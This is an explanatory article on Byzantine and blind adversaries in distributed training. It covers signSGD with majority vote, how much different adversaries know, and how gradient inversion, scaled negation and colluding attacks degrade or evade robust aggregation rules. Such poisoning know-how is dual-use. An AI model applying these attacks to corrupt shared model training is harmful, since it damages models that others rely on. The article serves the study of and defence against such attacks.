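# Blind and Byzantine adversaries in distributed learning

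## How distributed training combines gradients, and how workers can corrupt it

Distributed learning trains one machine-learning model on many computers at once. Each computer proposes a change to the model based on its own share of the data, and a fixed rule combines the proposals into a single change. Some computers may send false proposals because of a hardware fault, a software bug or a hostile owner. Researchers model such a machine in two main ways. A blind adversary distorts its own proposal by a set rule, for example by reversing it, without knowing the right answer or what the other machines have sent. A Byzantine adversary may send anything, may know what the honest machines have computed, and may act together with other adversaries.

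The risk is smallest when one company owns every machine in a data centre. It grows when strangers contribute machines, as some recent projects allow. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 72 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, with participants who could join and leave without approval. *Agora* (2026) documents a run in which 330 machines, most of them consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters in 40 days.

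### One round of training

A model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a loss function measures how badly the model does on the data. The gradient of the loss is a list of the same length. Each entry, or coordinate, is the slope of the loss in one parameter. If the slope is positive, raising the parameter makes the model worse, so training lowers the parameter. Gradient descent repeats these small steps many thousands of times.

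In the distributed version, a server holds the parameters x, and M workers hold or draw the data. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) describes a round as follows.

1. The server sends the current parameters to every worker.
2. Each worker draws a mini-batch, a small random sample of n training examples, and computes the average gradient over it. This is a stochastic gradient, an estimate of the true gradient over all the data.
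3. Each worker sends its estimate to the server.
4. The server applies an aggregation rule F, which turns the M messages into one vector, and updates the model: x ← x − η·F(g₁, g₂, …). The learning rate η sets the size of the step.

The round is synchronous, meaning the server waits for every worker before it moves on. If a worker sends nothing, the server in Blanchard and colleagues' model counts its message as zero. Most leading training runs still communicate at every step, according to Lidin and colleagues. To reduce communication in their own run, each participant took 30 steps alone and then shared a compressed version of the accumulated change. The participants then averaged the changes that a validator had accepted.

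Averaging, the usual aggregation rule, adds up the M values for each coordinate and divides by M. The coordinate-wise median instead takes the middle value for each coordinate. One misbehaving worker can change the average far more than the median. If four workers send values near 0.5 for some coordinate and a fifth sends −1,000, the average is about −200, while the median is still near 0.5.

### Why honest workers disagree

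A value of −1,000 is obviously corrupt here, but smaller distortions are harder to spot because honest workers draw different examples and so also get different values. This sampling noise shrinks as one over the square root of the batch size, so a worker must process four times as many examples to halve it.

If the true gradient of one coordinate is 0.5, and the gradient on a single example varies around this value with a standard deviation of 8, then a worker with a mini-batch of 256 examples has an estimate with a standard deviation of 8/√256 = 0.5. The signal-to-noise ratio S is the size of the true gradient coordinate divided by the standard deviation of the worker's estimate, so here S = 1. The sign accuracy p is the probability that the estimate has the same sign as the true gradient. If the noise is normally distributed, p is about 0.84. With 64 examples, S falls to 0.5 and p to 0.69;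 with 1,024 examples, S rises to 2 and p to 0.98.

The relationship between p and S depends on the shape of the noise. Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *signSGD with Majority Vote Is Communication Efficient and Fault Tolerant*, assume only that the noise has a single peak and is symmetric about its mean. Using an inequality that Gauss published in 1823, they show that the chance of a wrong sign, 1 − p, is at most 1/2 − S/(2√3) when S is at most 2/√3, or about 1.15. (A different formula applies for larger S.) At S = 1, p is therefore at least 0.79, a little below the 0.84 for normal noise. However small S is, an honest worker's sign is right at least half the time.

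Without the assumption, workers can report the wrong sign much more often. Bernstein and colleagues give the example of an estimate that equals 50 one time in ten and −1 the other nine times. Its mean, the true gradient, is +4.1, yet a worker reports a minus 90% of the time, and adding workers makes the wrong answer more certain. Real gradient noise seems to fit the assumption better. Bernstein, Wang and colleagues (2018) plotted it in *signSGD* for randomly chosen parameters of two image-recognition networks, and all the distributions had one peak and looked roughly symmetric.

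Symmetric noise can still be large. The majority-vote paper also reports S for every coordinate of a small image-recognition network during training, with mini-batches of 128. By about the fortieth pass through the data, S had fallen below 1.15 on every coordinate and stayed there. If the noise was normally distributed, each honest worker was by then sending the wrong sign for each coordinate at least one time in eight.

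### signSGD with majority vote

This matters most for signSGD with majority vote, in which workers send only signs. Steps 1 and 2 of the round are as before. Each worker then replaces every coordinate of its estimate with that coordinate's sign, +1 or −1, and sends these signs to the server. The server adds up the signs for each coordinate and keeps only the sign of the total, which is the majority sign. Every parameter then moves by exactly η in the direction opposite to its majority sign.

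Signum is signSGD with momentum, a running average of past gradients that smooths out some of the noise. Each worker keeps a vector v, updates it in each round by v ← (1 − β)·g + β·v, where g is its new gradient estimate, and sends the sign of each entry of v. A typical β is 0.9, and setting β to zero gives signSGD.

A small case shows how the vote works. Let the true gradient on three coordinates be (0.5, −0.2, 0.05), and let each of five honest workers have normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. S is then 1, 0.4 and 0.1, and p is 0.84, 0.66 and 0.54. One draw might look like this:

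| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 0.9 | −0.6 | −0.3 | + − − |
| Worker 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | + + + |
| Worker 3 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.2 | − − − |
| Worker 4 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.6 | + − + |
| Worker 5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.1 | + + − |
| Majority vote | 4 plus, 1 minus | 2 plus, 3 minus | 2 plus, 3 minus | + − − |
| True gradient | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.05 | + − + |

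The server lowers the first parameter by η and raises the other two. The third move is in the wrong direction, but it does little harm because the slope there is slight. Averaging would have got all three signs right on this draw. The mean is (0.5, −0.14, 0.08), and its third coordinate is positive because the two positive values there were large. The vote ignores magnitude. The median is (0.7, −0.1, −0.1), which has the same wrong sign as the vote, because with an odd number of workers and no exact zeros, the majority sign is always the sign of the coordinate-wise median.

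Over many draws, voting helps more on some coordinates than on others. Going from one worker to five raises the chance of a right answer from 84% to 97% on the first coordinate, from 66% to 77% on the second, and only from 54% to 57% on the third. An even number of workers can also tie, and implementations handle ties differently. *SignMuon* (Mishra, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counts a tie as a plus. In the code for *SignSGD* (Akoun and Meyer, 2022), a tie gives zero, so the gradient step leaves the parameter unchanged.

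The method was originally attractive because it reduces communication. Workers send one bit for the sign of each gradient coordinate instead of the usual 32 bits, so each message is 32 times smaller. For a model with a billion parameters, that means 125 megabytes instead of 4 gigabytes. The reduction applies in both directions, since the server also sends back only signs. SignMuon loses some of this reduction because it has no server. Every worker sends its signs to every other worker and counts the votes itself, so the traffic grows with the number of workers. By the formulas of Mishra and colleagues, the reduction in transmission relative to 32-bit averaging shrinks to fourfold at 16 workers and would vanish at 64. In the image-recognition tests of the majority-vote paper, communication was often four times faster than with a standard library, but training as a whole took only about 25%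 less time because the computing was no faster.

signSGD's steps are also less effective than those of Adam, the standard optimiser for language models. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (Orvieto and Gower, 2025) compared optimisers by training small language models on a single gradient stream, without voting, and measuring their perplexity, a measure of prediction error. Plain gradient descent ended at 53.6, signSGD at 36.8, Signum at 23.2 and Adam at 21.9. Adding momentum to signSGD, as Signum does, therefore closed most of the gap to Adam, although Adam matched Signum with three quarters of the training budget. Researchers are still developing methods that use the vote. SignMuon combines it with Muon, a newer optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a whole, and was tested on models of up to 1.56 billion parameters.

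Majority voting also matters for the study of adversaries because it gives each worker only one vote per coordinate, so a worker cannot gain influence by sending a large value such as −1,000.

### Where the word "Byzantine" comes from

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) imagines several divisions of an army camped around an enemy city. Their generals can communicate only by messenger and must agree on a plan, such as whether to attack or retreat. Some of them are traitors, who "may do anything they wish". Pease, Shostak and Lamport had worked out the same problem for computer processors two years earlier, in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, without using the generals or the word "Byzantine".

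Agreement is hard in the story because a traitor can tell different generals different things. Suppose a commander sends orders to two lieutenants. The first receives "attack", but the second tells him the order was "retreat". Either the commander or the second lieutenant is lying, and the first lieutenant can't tell which. Lamport and colleagues proved that, with unsigned messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal.

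In 2017 two groups brought the word into machine learning, and its meaning shifted. Blanchard and colleagues let a Byzantine worker send the server any vector whatever, with full knowledge of the other workers' vectors and of the aggregation rule. Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, who had phones and other personal devices in mind, went further. Their adversaries know all the data on every machine and even the server's random numbers, they can collude, and the attacker may control different machines from one round to the next. In both papers, though, the server itself is trustworthy. It receives one message from each worker and makes one decision, so there is no agreement left to reach. What the honest side needs is an update that still reduces the loss, and for that both papers ask for an honest majority, with a small margin, where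 the generals needed two-thirds. (A scheme without a server, in which workers count the votes themselves, could bring the older problem back, since a worker might send different signs to different peers.)

This second meaning is now the usual one. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) trace their field to the Byzantine generals problem and treat the field's central task as statistical estimation of the mean of the honest vectors without knowing which ones are honest.

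Lamport and colleagues remarked that if the generals decided by majority vote, a few traitors could swing the result only when the loyal generals were almost evenly divided, in which case neither decision could be called bad. In training, honest workers divide almost evenly whenever S is small, but one sign is still right and the other wrong. A wrong sign does little harm if S is small because the slope is slight, but it may do much more if S is small because the noise is large, since the slope may then be steep.

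Using "Byzantine" loosely has also hidden a gap between what the majority-vote paper claims and what it proves. The paper claims "a notion of Byzantine fault tolerance", but its proof covers only blind adversaries, and it states that this model is not the most general. Akoun and Meyer compared blind and Byzantine adversaries on the same vote. *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote* (Mengoli, Moll and colleagues, 2025) considers adversaries that know the true gradient and collude.

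The five workers above show why an adversary's knowledge might matter. If worker 3 is an adversary and blindly inverts its own signs, it sends + + +, and the vote comes out as + + +. This makes the second coordinate wrong but corrects the third, where worker 3's own estimate was wrong. If worker 3 knows the true gradient, it sends − + − instead, the vote comes out as + + −, and the second and third coordinates are both wrong. How far does protection against a worker that merely inverts its gradient also protect against one that knows what the others send?

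## What an adversary knows, what it can send and whether it coordinates

Worker 3 sent three signs and acted alone in both attacks, which differed only in what it knew. Adversaries can also differ in which messages they can send and whether they coordinate, and a change in any of the three can decide whether a defence works. Papers often describe all three with a single word, such as "blind" or "Byzantine", whose meaning can vary between papers.

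### Two meanings of "blind"

Bernstein and colleagues define a blind multiplicative adversary. In round t it computes a gradient estimate g̃ₜ as an honest worker would, multiplies it coordinate by coordinate with a vector vₜ, and sends the result. It may choose any vₜ but must do so before it sees g̃ₜ. It could rescale its gradient (vₜ = 1,000 everywhere), randomise the signs (each entry of vₜ is +1 or −1 at random) or invert the gradient (vₜ = −1 everywhere). When workers send only signs, rescaling has no effect, and the adversary can only keep or flip each sign.

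Akoun and Meyer call an adversary blind if it does not know the other workers' gradients. They argue that any attack by such an adversary amounts to inverting its own gradient, because the server receives only signs. Their formal definition allows only this attack.

One adversary is therefore blind to its own gradient and the other to everyone else's. A worker that cannot see its own gradient cannot choose its message. Suppose it has learned that the true sign of a coordinate is plus and wants to send a minus. It can only keep or flip a sign it has not seen. Flipping produces a minus with probability p, the chance that its own estimate was right, and keeping produces one with probability 1 − p. With symmetric, single-peaked noise, p is at least one half, so the worker should always flip, as it would if it knew nothing. Bernstein and colleagues' definition does not rule out an adversary that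 knows the true gradient, but that knowledge would not help it in a sign vote.

Being unable to see the other workers' gradients limits an adversary less than Akoun and Meyer suggest. On the earlier coordinate with a true gradient of 0.5, a worker that inverts an estimate from 256 examples votes wrongly 84% of the time. If it processes 1,024 examples before inverting, it votes wrongly 98% of the time, still without seeing any other worker's gradient. A worker could also ignore its own gradient and send a plus on every coordinate. That vote does as much harm as any an all-knowing adversary could cast wherever the true gradient is negative, but it helps wherever the true gradient is positive. Neither the worker that uses 1,024 examples nor the one that always sends a plus fits Bernstein and colleagues' definition, because neither sends the estimate the protocol requires, multiplied by a vector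 chosen in advance.

The safest definition of a blind adversary combines the two conditions, so that it knows neither the true gradient nor the other workers' gradients when it fixes its rule. Statisticians similarly distinguish oblivious adversaries, which choose their corruptions before seeing the honest data, from adaptive ones. *ByGARS* (Regatti, Chen and Gupta, 2020) uses an even narrower definition, in which the adversary draws a random multiplier each round from a distribution that stays the same throughout training, so a server could learn over time how it tends to behave.

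### What an adversary can know

Akoun and Meyer's Byzantine adversary may send an arbitrary value, knows the other workers' gradients and may collude with other adversaries. Blanchard and colleagues also assume that it knows the aggregation rule. Akoun and Meyer do not mention the true gradient in their definition, but they assume in their proof that the adversaries know its sign.

Mengoli and colleagues are more explicit. Their omniscient adversaries have four kinds of knowledge:

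- the gradients of all the adversaries, which they share before they vote;
- the true gradient in the current round;
- the gradients that the honest workers submit in that round;
- the current and past values of the loss function, but not its future values.

Mengoli and colleagues argue that the most damaging attack on a majority vote is for every adversary to send the opposite of the true gradient's sign on every coordinate. A worker that knows the true gradient can do this without reading anyone's messages or talking to the other adversaries. Any worker can estimate the loss by running the model on its own data.

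An adversary that sees the honest workers' gradients still has to estimate the true one. In the example with five workers, suppose worker 3 sees only the signs of the other four workers' gradients. They are split two against two on the second and third coordinates. Worker 3's own estimates are negative on both, so its best guess is that both true signs are minus, and it votes plus. The guess is wrong on the third coordinate, where its vote helps the honest workers. If worker 3 sees the others' values as well as their signs, it can average all five estimates to get (0.5, −0.14, 0.08), which has the correct sign on every coordinate. It then sends − + − and does as much damage as if it had known the true gradient.

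Adversaries that see no honest gradients can still pool their own. Mengoli and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, with 27 workers in total. Each adversary computed a gradient on its own data, then the adversaries took a majority vote and sent the opposite of the result. On the three coordinates of the example, thirteen such adversaries would find the true sign 99.8%, 88% and 62% of the time. The adversaries in the digit tests were therefore weaker than the omniscient ones in the definition, particularly on noisy coordinates. (In a simpler test on an artificial problem, the adversaries did have the exact gradient.) Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, also limited colluders to their own data and had them use it to estimate the average and spread of the honest messages.

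Much of the work on partial knowledge comes from federated learning, in which workers such as phones or hospitals train a shared model while keeping their data private. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) classify attackers by whether they know the aggregation rule, and by whether they know the data and models of every worker or only of the workers they control. They treat knowledge of every worker as an upper bound on the threat, because an attacker could rarely get it in practice. An attacker that does not know the rule can guess one and design its messages to defeat it. Fang and colleagues found that such messages could also damage models trained with other rules, to varying degrees.

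Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, distinguish four adversaries by whether they know the honest gradients, the aggregation rule, both or neither. An adversary that knows only the rule uses gradients computed from the unaltered data on its own devices in place of the honest ones. An adversary that knows only the honest gradients cannot tell which filter its message must pass, so it chooses the message cautiously. In one of their attacks, it keeps the message no farther from any honest gradient than the two most distant honest gradients are from each other. An adversary that knows neither can combine these two approaches.

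Shejwalkar and Houmansadr call this last adversary the weakest possible in federated learning, but it is far stronger than a blind one because it sees the current model, can send any vector and pools the data of all the devices it controls. It may also do almost as much damage without knowing the rule. In one comparison on CIFAR10, a standard set of small images, attackers who could not see the honest gradients lowered accuracy by 45.6 percentage points if they knew the rule and by 44.5 if they did not.

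### What an adversary can send

A Byzantine worker in Blanchard and colleagues' model may send any vector, but a real server can at least reject messages in the wrong format, so the protocol sets some of the limits on an adversary. In signSGD with majority vote, even an omniscient adversary has only two votes to choose from on each coordinate. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) studies systems in which workers randomise their reports to protect their data. It defines an attacker who may submit any values that fit the format of those reports. The paper varies the attacker's knowledge separately. The attacker may know both the number of honest workers and their reports, only the number, or neither.

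Someone who can alter only a worker's training data has less freedom. The worker's software still computes the gradient correctly, so its message must be a gradient that some data could produce. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the function max(x, y). Its slope in x is always 0 or 1, so no false data can make a worker report −1,000 for it. Such an attacker may also be unable to see the model being trained. In the deployed systems the paper describes, a phone uses a separate model from the one being trained, and an attacker has to break into the device to read the one being trained.

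### Whether adversaries coordinate

Two adversaries that coordinate can sometimes do what one cannot. Blanchard and colleagues consider a server that picks the message with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, which is the message nearest the average. Suppose four honest workers send values near 0.5 and one adversary sends 1,000. The average is about 200, which is nearer to the honest values than to 1,000, so the server picks an honest value. Now suppose two of the five workers are adversaries, and they send 1,000 and 250. The average is about 250, so the server picks 250. The adversaries only have to agree on these two numbers beforehand, and they don't need to know anything about anyone's gradient.

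Not everyone would call this collusion. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) defines an attack as non-collusive if the adversaries share no information while they prepare their messages. Let Pᵢ be what adversary i knew before the round, including its program, its data and the models it has received, and let Kᵢ be everything it knows when it prepares its message. The attack is non-collusive if (Kᵢ − Pᵢ) ∩ (Kⱼ − Pⱼ) is empty for every pair of adversaries, meaning that no two of them learn the same thing during the round. The newest model has to count as prior knowledge, because every participating worker receives it and otherwise no attack would qualify. By this definition, the attack in which the adversaries sent 1,000 and 250 is non-collusive. So is an attack by malware that infects thousands of phones with the same instructions, the case Mouri and colleagues have in mind.

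A shared plan is therefore much easier to arrange than communication during training. Communication lets adversaries pool their data or divide up their votes, as in Akoun and Meyer's attack, where they collect the honest workers' signs and, if the vote is close enough, try to force an exact tie so that the parameter does not move. A plan can also cover many rounds, because an adversary can keep pushing in the same direction without talking to anyone. Xie, Fang and Gong (*PoisonedFL*, 2024) think that earlier attacks were weaker than they could have been because the adversaries kept their messages consistent with each other only within a round.

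The main definitions compare as follows.

| Adversary | Knowledge | Permitted message | Coordination | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind multiplicative (Bernstein and colleagues) | Not its own current gradient; nothing specified about the others' | Its gradient times a vector chosen beforehand | Not specified | Inverts its gradient |
| Multiplicative noise (Regatti and colleagues) | Needs none | Its gradient times a random number from a fixed distribution | Not needed | Reverses its gradient in every round |
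| Blind (Akoun and Meyer) | Not the others' gradients | Its own signs, inverted | Not specified | Inverts its signs |
| Data only (Shejwalkar and colleagues) | The data on its devices, but not the current model | Any gradient that some data could produce | May share data | Mislabels training examples |
| Non-collusive (Mouri and colleagues) | Its own data and the models it receives | Any vector | Shared plan only | Adjusts a preset distortion to the models it has seen |
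| Colluders with their own data (Baruch and colleagues) | The data of all the colluders | Any vector | Full | Stay within the estimated spread of honest messages |
| Rule only (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr) | The rule and the colluders' data | Any vector | Full | Tailor the message to the rule |
| Honest gradients only (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr) | The honest gradients, but not the rule | Any vector | Full | Stay as close to the honest messages as these are to each other |
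| Byzantine (Akoun and Meyer) | The others' gradients | Any value; in a vote, either sign | Full | Force a tie |
| Omniscient (Mengoli and colleagues) | The true gradient, all workers' gradients, past and present loss | Either sign | Full | Send the opposite of each true sign |
| Byzantine (Blanchard and colleagues) | The rule and all the other vectors | Any vector | Full | Cancel the sum of the honest gradients |

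### Why blindness is hard to guarantee

A defence that works only against blind adversaries depends on them staying blind, which training makes difficult. A worker needs the current model to compute a gradient, so the server has to reveal how the model has changed. In signSGD with majority vote, the server sends the majority sign of every coordinate to every worker, including adversaries. Averaging reveals more, because a worker can calculate the average gradient from the change in the parameters, multiply it by the number of workers, M, and subtract its own message to get the exact sum of the other workers' messages.

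This information is one round old, but if the steps are small, the true gradient changes little from one round to the next. Suppose five workers are all honest for one round on the three coordinates of the example, and the true signs stay the same in the next. A worker that then sends the opposite of each broadcast sign votes wrongly as often as the majority was right, which is 97%, 77% and 57% of the time. It would vote wrongly only 84%, 66% and 54% of the time if it inverted its own gradient instead.

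The adversary can do better by waiting, because workers draw new examples in each round. After nine honest rounds, the more frequent broadcast sign on the third coordinate would be right 68% of the time. But once adversaries start to corrupt the vote, the broadcasts become less reliable for them too, and near a minimum the true signs may change every few steps.

Momentum makes it hard to keep a worker blind to its own gradient. In Signum with β = 0.9, each worker sends the signs of a momentum vector, and nine-tenths of that vector comes from the previous round. Even on a coordinate where the true gradient is zero, the new sign would match the previous one about 86% of the time if the noise is normal. An adversary that must choose vₜ before it sees g̃ₜ therefore has a good idea of what it will multiply. Bernstein and colleagues avoid this problem in their proof by turning momentum off.

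The attack in *XFED* is the best evidence that an adversary can attack effectively knowing only its own data and the models the server broadcasts. Each adversary computes an honest update from its data and adds a multiple of a preset distortion. It sets the multiple using the sequence of models it has received, without knowing the aggregation rule or any other worker's update. Mouri and colleagues report that on six datasets the attack got past eight defences and did more damage than six earlier attacks, although a server with trusted data could limit the harm. These adversaries fit Akoun and Meyer's description of a blind adversary because they do not know other workers' gradients, but they do far more than invert their own.

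Blindness is more plausible when workers seldom take part. In the largest federated systems, the server sends the newest model only to the small fraction of devices it picks for each round. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that an attacker could realistically break into at most 0.01% of devices. If the server picks 50 devices per round, this attacker would see the model in about one round in 200, and the gradient may change a great deal in between. In a data centre, every worker takes part in every round, so an attacker who controls even one worker sees the model every time.

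### Why researchers assume the worst case

Blanchard and colleagues require a rule to work whatever the adversaries send. Let g be the true gradient and let f of the workers be Byzantine. The rule F is resilient if, for every choice of the f Byzantine vectors, including vectors that depend on the honest ones, its expected output satisfies

⟨E[F], g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin θ)·‖g‖² > 0

for some angle θ of less than 90 degrees. The left-hand side is the inner product of the expected output and the true gradient. If it is positive, the average update points downhill. (A second condition limits how much the output can vary.) The definition places no limit on what the adversaries know or how they coordinate, so a rule that meets it is also safe against blind workers, colluders and attacks that nobody has thought of yet, as long as there are no more than f adversaries and the assumptions about the honest workers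 hold.

Mengoli and colleagues also use "Byzantine" to mean "worst case". Jin and colleagues rate attackers by their probability of sending the wrong sign, and Mengoli and colleagues object that a Byzantine attacker need not follow any probability the defender assigns to it.

Tests against particular attacks are a poor substitute for such a guarantee. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tried two attacks on the coordinate-wise median, using the Purchase classification dataset. In both, 20% of the workers were adversaries who knew the honest gradients and the aggregation rule. Fang and colleagues' attack lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's own attack lowered it by 11.0. Testing against the first attack alone would have made the median look almost immune. According to Baruch and colleagues, earlier defences had a similar weakness because their designers expected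 adversaries to make large changes, and small, coordinated ones got through.

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that worst-case analysis has led to conclusions that do not hold for systems in use. Some published attacks assume control of a quarter of the workers, which would mean 250 million phones for a keyboard app with a billion installations. This is a strong argument for expecting fewer adversaries, but a much weaker one for assuming that they are blind. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider two kinds of attacker realistic, and the one that can alter messages directly also knows the aggregation rule, sees the model whenever the server picks one of its devices, and changes its attack as training goes on.

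## Workers that invert their own gradients

Reversing its own gradient is the simplest attack a blind adversary can make. It requires no knowledge of the other workers, and a sign error in the code has the same effect. The harm depends on how the server combines the messages and, if the server averages them, on whether the adversary also scales up the reversed gradient.

### Inversion and the average

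Suppose a fraction α of the workers send the exact negative of their estimates. An honest message has the true gradient g as its mean and an inverted one has −g, so the average of all the messages has the mean

(1 − α)g − αg = (1 − 2α)g.

Each inverter cancels one honest worker. If the fraction of inverters, α, is below one half, the expected average still points in the same direction as the true gradient g, and training still reduces the loss, but more slowly. The inner product of the expected average with g is (1 − 2α)‖g‖². *Fall of Empires* (2019) also uses the inner product with the true gradient to test an update. With 40% of the workers inverting, the expected step is a fifth its normal length. If those workers instead sent nothing and the server counted them as zeros, they would shorten the expected step by half as much.

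When 40% of workers invert their gradients, a fivefold increase in the learning rate would restore the length of the step but also magnify the noise. An inverted estimate is as noisy as an honest one, so the noise in the average stays the same while the signal shrinks. To restore the original signal-to-noise ratio, the server would need 1/(1 − 2α)² times as many workers, where α is the fraction that invert. At 40%, that is 25 times as many.

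Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, trained a small image-recognition network with ten workers, four of which sent the exact negatives of their gradients. With plain averaging, the network still learned but lost a lot of accuracy. It reached 81.4% on CIFAR10, compared with 91.7% for the honest workers alone, and 38.3% on CIFAR100, a harder set with 100 classes instead of ten, compared with 68.0%.

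Three rules designed to resist Byzantine workers did worse than plain averaging in the same CIFAR10 test. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the messages, reached 59.7%. Krum, a filter that picks the message closest to its neighbours, reached 57.0%, and the coordinate-wise median reached 22.0%. Four adversaries in ten is more than Krum can tolerate in theory, but even with three it reached only 70.9%. The rules probably did worse because, when the noise is much larger than the gradient, an inverted message is barely farther from the others than an honest one. A filter then cannot separate the two, and it loses the noise reduction that averaging provides.

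The advantage of averaging is less clear in other tests. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023) reports a test on CIFAR10 with a different network, in which five of 20 workers inverted their gradients. The attack lowered averaging's accuracy from 82.4% to 57.6%. Krum did better under attack, at 65.2%, but it had reached only 67.5% with no adversaries, so most of its shortfall from 82.4% came from the filter itself.

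The formula (1 − 2α)g also depends on every worker having similar data. When Li and colleagues split a set of handwritten digits evenly, five inverters among 20 workers lowered the accuracy of a model trained by averaging only from 97.1% to 95.2%. When they gave the workers very different mixtures of digits, accuracy fell from 96.7% to 18.2%. If the inverters hold more than half of the examples of some digit, the average trains the model to get that digit wrong, even though most workers are honest.

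Inversion can also do more harm when workers take many local steps before they report. In Li and colleagues' test, workers took 50 local steps, and the inverters reversed every one. Averaging then did no better than guessing on either the digits or CIFAR10, even with the data split evenly. An inverter that climbs the loss for 50 steps probably meets increasingly steep slopes, so the total change it reports may be much larger than an honest worker's.

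### Enlarging the inverted gradient

An adversary can get the same result on purpose by multiplying its gradient by −c, where c is greater than 1. The expected average becomes

(1 − α)g − cαg = (1 − (1 + c)α)g,

which points the wrong way as soon as α exceeds 1/(1 + c). For c = 10, the threshold is one worker in eleven, or about 9%. One adversary among ten workers is therefore enough, since nine honest gradients minus ten leaves an average of −0.1g. Among 100 workers, nine adversaries leave a hundredth of the true gradient, and a tenth adversary reverses it. At c = 100, one worker in 100 can reverse the average alone.

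Li and colleagues derive the same threshold for adversaries that know the honest gradients and send a negative multiple of the mean of those gradients. With five adversaries among 20 workers, the multiple has to exceed 3 in magnitude. At 0.5, averaging still reached 81.2% accuracy on CIFAR10, but at 100 it did no better than guessing.

Papers use "sign flipping" for both exact and scaled negation, which makes their results look more contradictory than they are. Allen-Zhu and colleagues use it for exact negatives, under which averaging can still work. In *RSA* (2018), sign-flipping workers multiply their messages by −4, which lowers the threshold for defeating averaging from one half of the workers to one fifth. Plain averaging failed in both of that paper's tests, with four and with eight adversaries.

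### Why the majority vote withstands inversion

A vote removes the option of enlarging. Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient and Byzantine Fault Tolerant*, proved that training by majority vote converges if fewer than half of the workers are blind multiplicative adversaries, the kind that multiply their gradient by a vector chosen before they see it. (The conference record of Bernstein and colleagues has a title without the word "Byzantine".)

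The proof makes four assumptions:

- The loss cannot fall below some value f*.
- The slope in each parameter changes smoothly, at a rate limited by a constant Lᵢ for coordinate i.
- The workers' estimates are independent, have the true gradient as their mean, and have a standard deviation of at most σᵢ when computed on a single example.
- The noise in each coordinate has a single peak and is symmetric about its mean.

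Bernstein and colleagues also switch off momentum and weight decay, a common addition to training that pulls every parameter towards zero.

The argument starts with the earlier limit on wrong signs, 1 − p ≤ 1/2 − S/(2√3), which holds when S is at most 2/√3. A worker reports the wrong sign only if its noise is larger than the true slope and points against it. Gauss's inequality limits how often single-peaked noise can be that large, and by symmetry only half of those cases point the wrong way. For larger S, the same reasoning gives

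1 − p ≤ 2/(9S²).

At S = 2, for example, a worker is wrong at most 5.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% if the noise is normal. Mengoli and colleagues replace the two cases with a single formula, 1 − p ≤ 1/2 − S/(2√(4 + S²)). It is less precise, with a limit of 14.6% at S = 2, but it leads directly to an inequality that the proof needs later:

p(1 − p)/(p − 1/2)² ≤ 4/S².

**Inversion is the most damaging blind strategy.** As already shown, a blind adversary in a sign vote can only keep or flip each sign. It should always flip, because flipping lowers the chance that its vote is right from p to 1 − p. This holds for each adversary whatever the other workers do, so the proof only needs to cover the case where every adversary flips every sign.

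Flipping at random is milder. *SignSGD with Federated Defense* (2024) defines an attack in which a worker flips each sign with probability r. If p is 0.84, such a worker votes correctly 84% of the time when r = 0, half the time when r = 0.5 and 16% of the time when r = 1. (A worker that always inverts is as informative as an honest one to a server that knows it inverts, which some defences exploit.)

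**The number of correct votes.** Let Z be the number of correct votes on one coordinate. The (1 − α)M honest workers are each right with probability p and the αM inverters with probability 1 − p, so the mean of Z is

(1 − α)Mp + αM(1 − p) = M/2 + (1 − 2α)M(p − 1/2).

This is above M/2 when α < 1/2 and p > 1/2, so the correct side wins on average. The factor 1 − 2α also shrinks the average gradient. The variance of Z is Mp(1 − p) with or without inverters, because a vote that is right with probability 1 − p has the same variance as one that is right with probability p.

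**The chance that the vote fails.** The vote fails if Z falls to M/2 or below, which means falling short of its mean by at least λ = (1 − 2α)M(p − 1/2). Cantelli's inequality limits the probability that any random variable falls that far short, using only its variance V:

P(failure) ≤ 1/(1 + λ²/V) ≤ √V/(2λ).

The second step uses the fact that 1 + x² is never less than 2x. Substituting V and λ, and then the inequality for p from above, gives

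P(failure) ≤ 1/((1 − 2α)S√M).

The bound is loose, especially for small groups. With one inverter among seven workers and S = 1, it allows a failure rate of 53%, but the vote fails only about 5% of the time if the noise is normally distributed. With three inverters among seven, the bound exceeds 1, so it gives no information. The exact chances of a correct vote under normally distributed noise are as follows.

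| Workers | S = 1 | S = 0.4 | S = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 honest | 99% | 81% | 59% |
| 6 honest, 1 inverting | 95% | 74% | 56% |
| 5 honest, 2 inverting | 86% | 65% | 54% |
| 4 honest, 3 inverting | 66% | 55% | 51% |
| 1 honest worker alone | 84% | 66% | 54% |

Two inverters among seven workers cancel nearly all the benefit of having more than one worker. With three, the vote is right less often than a single honest worker, so the server would do better to use only one trusted worker. The vote is still right more than half the time, which is all that convergence requires.

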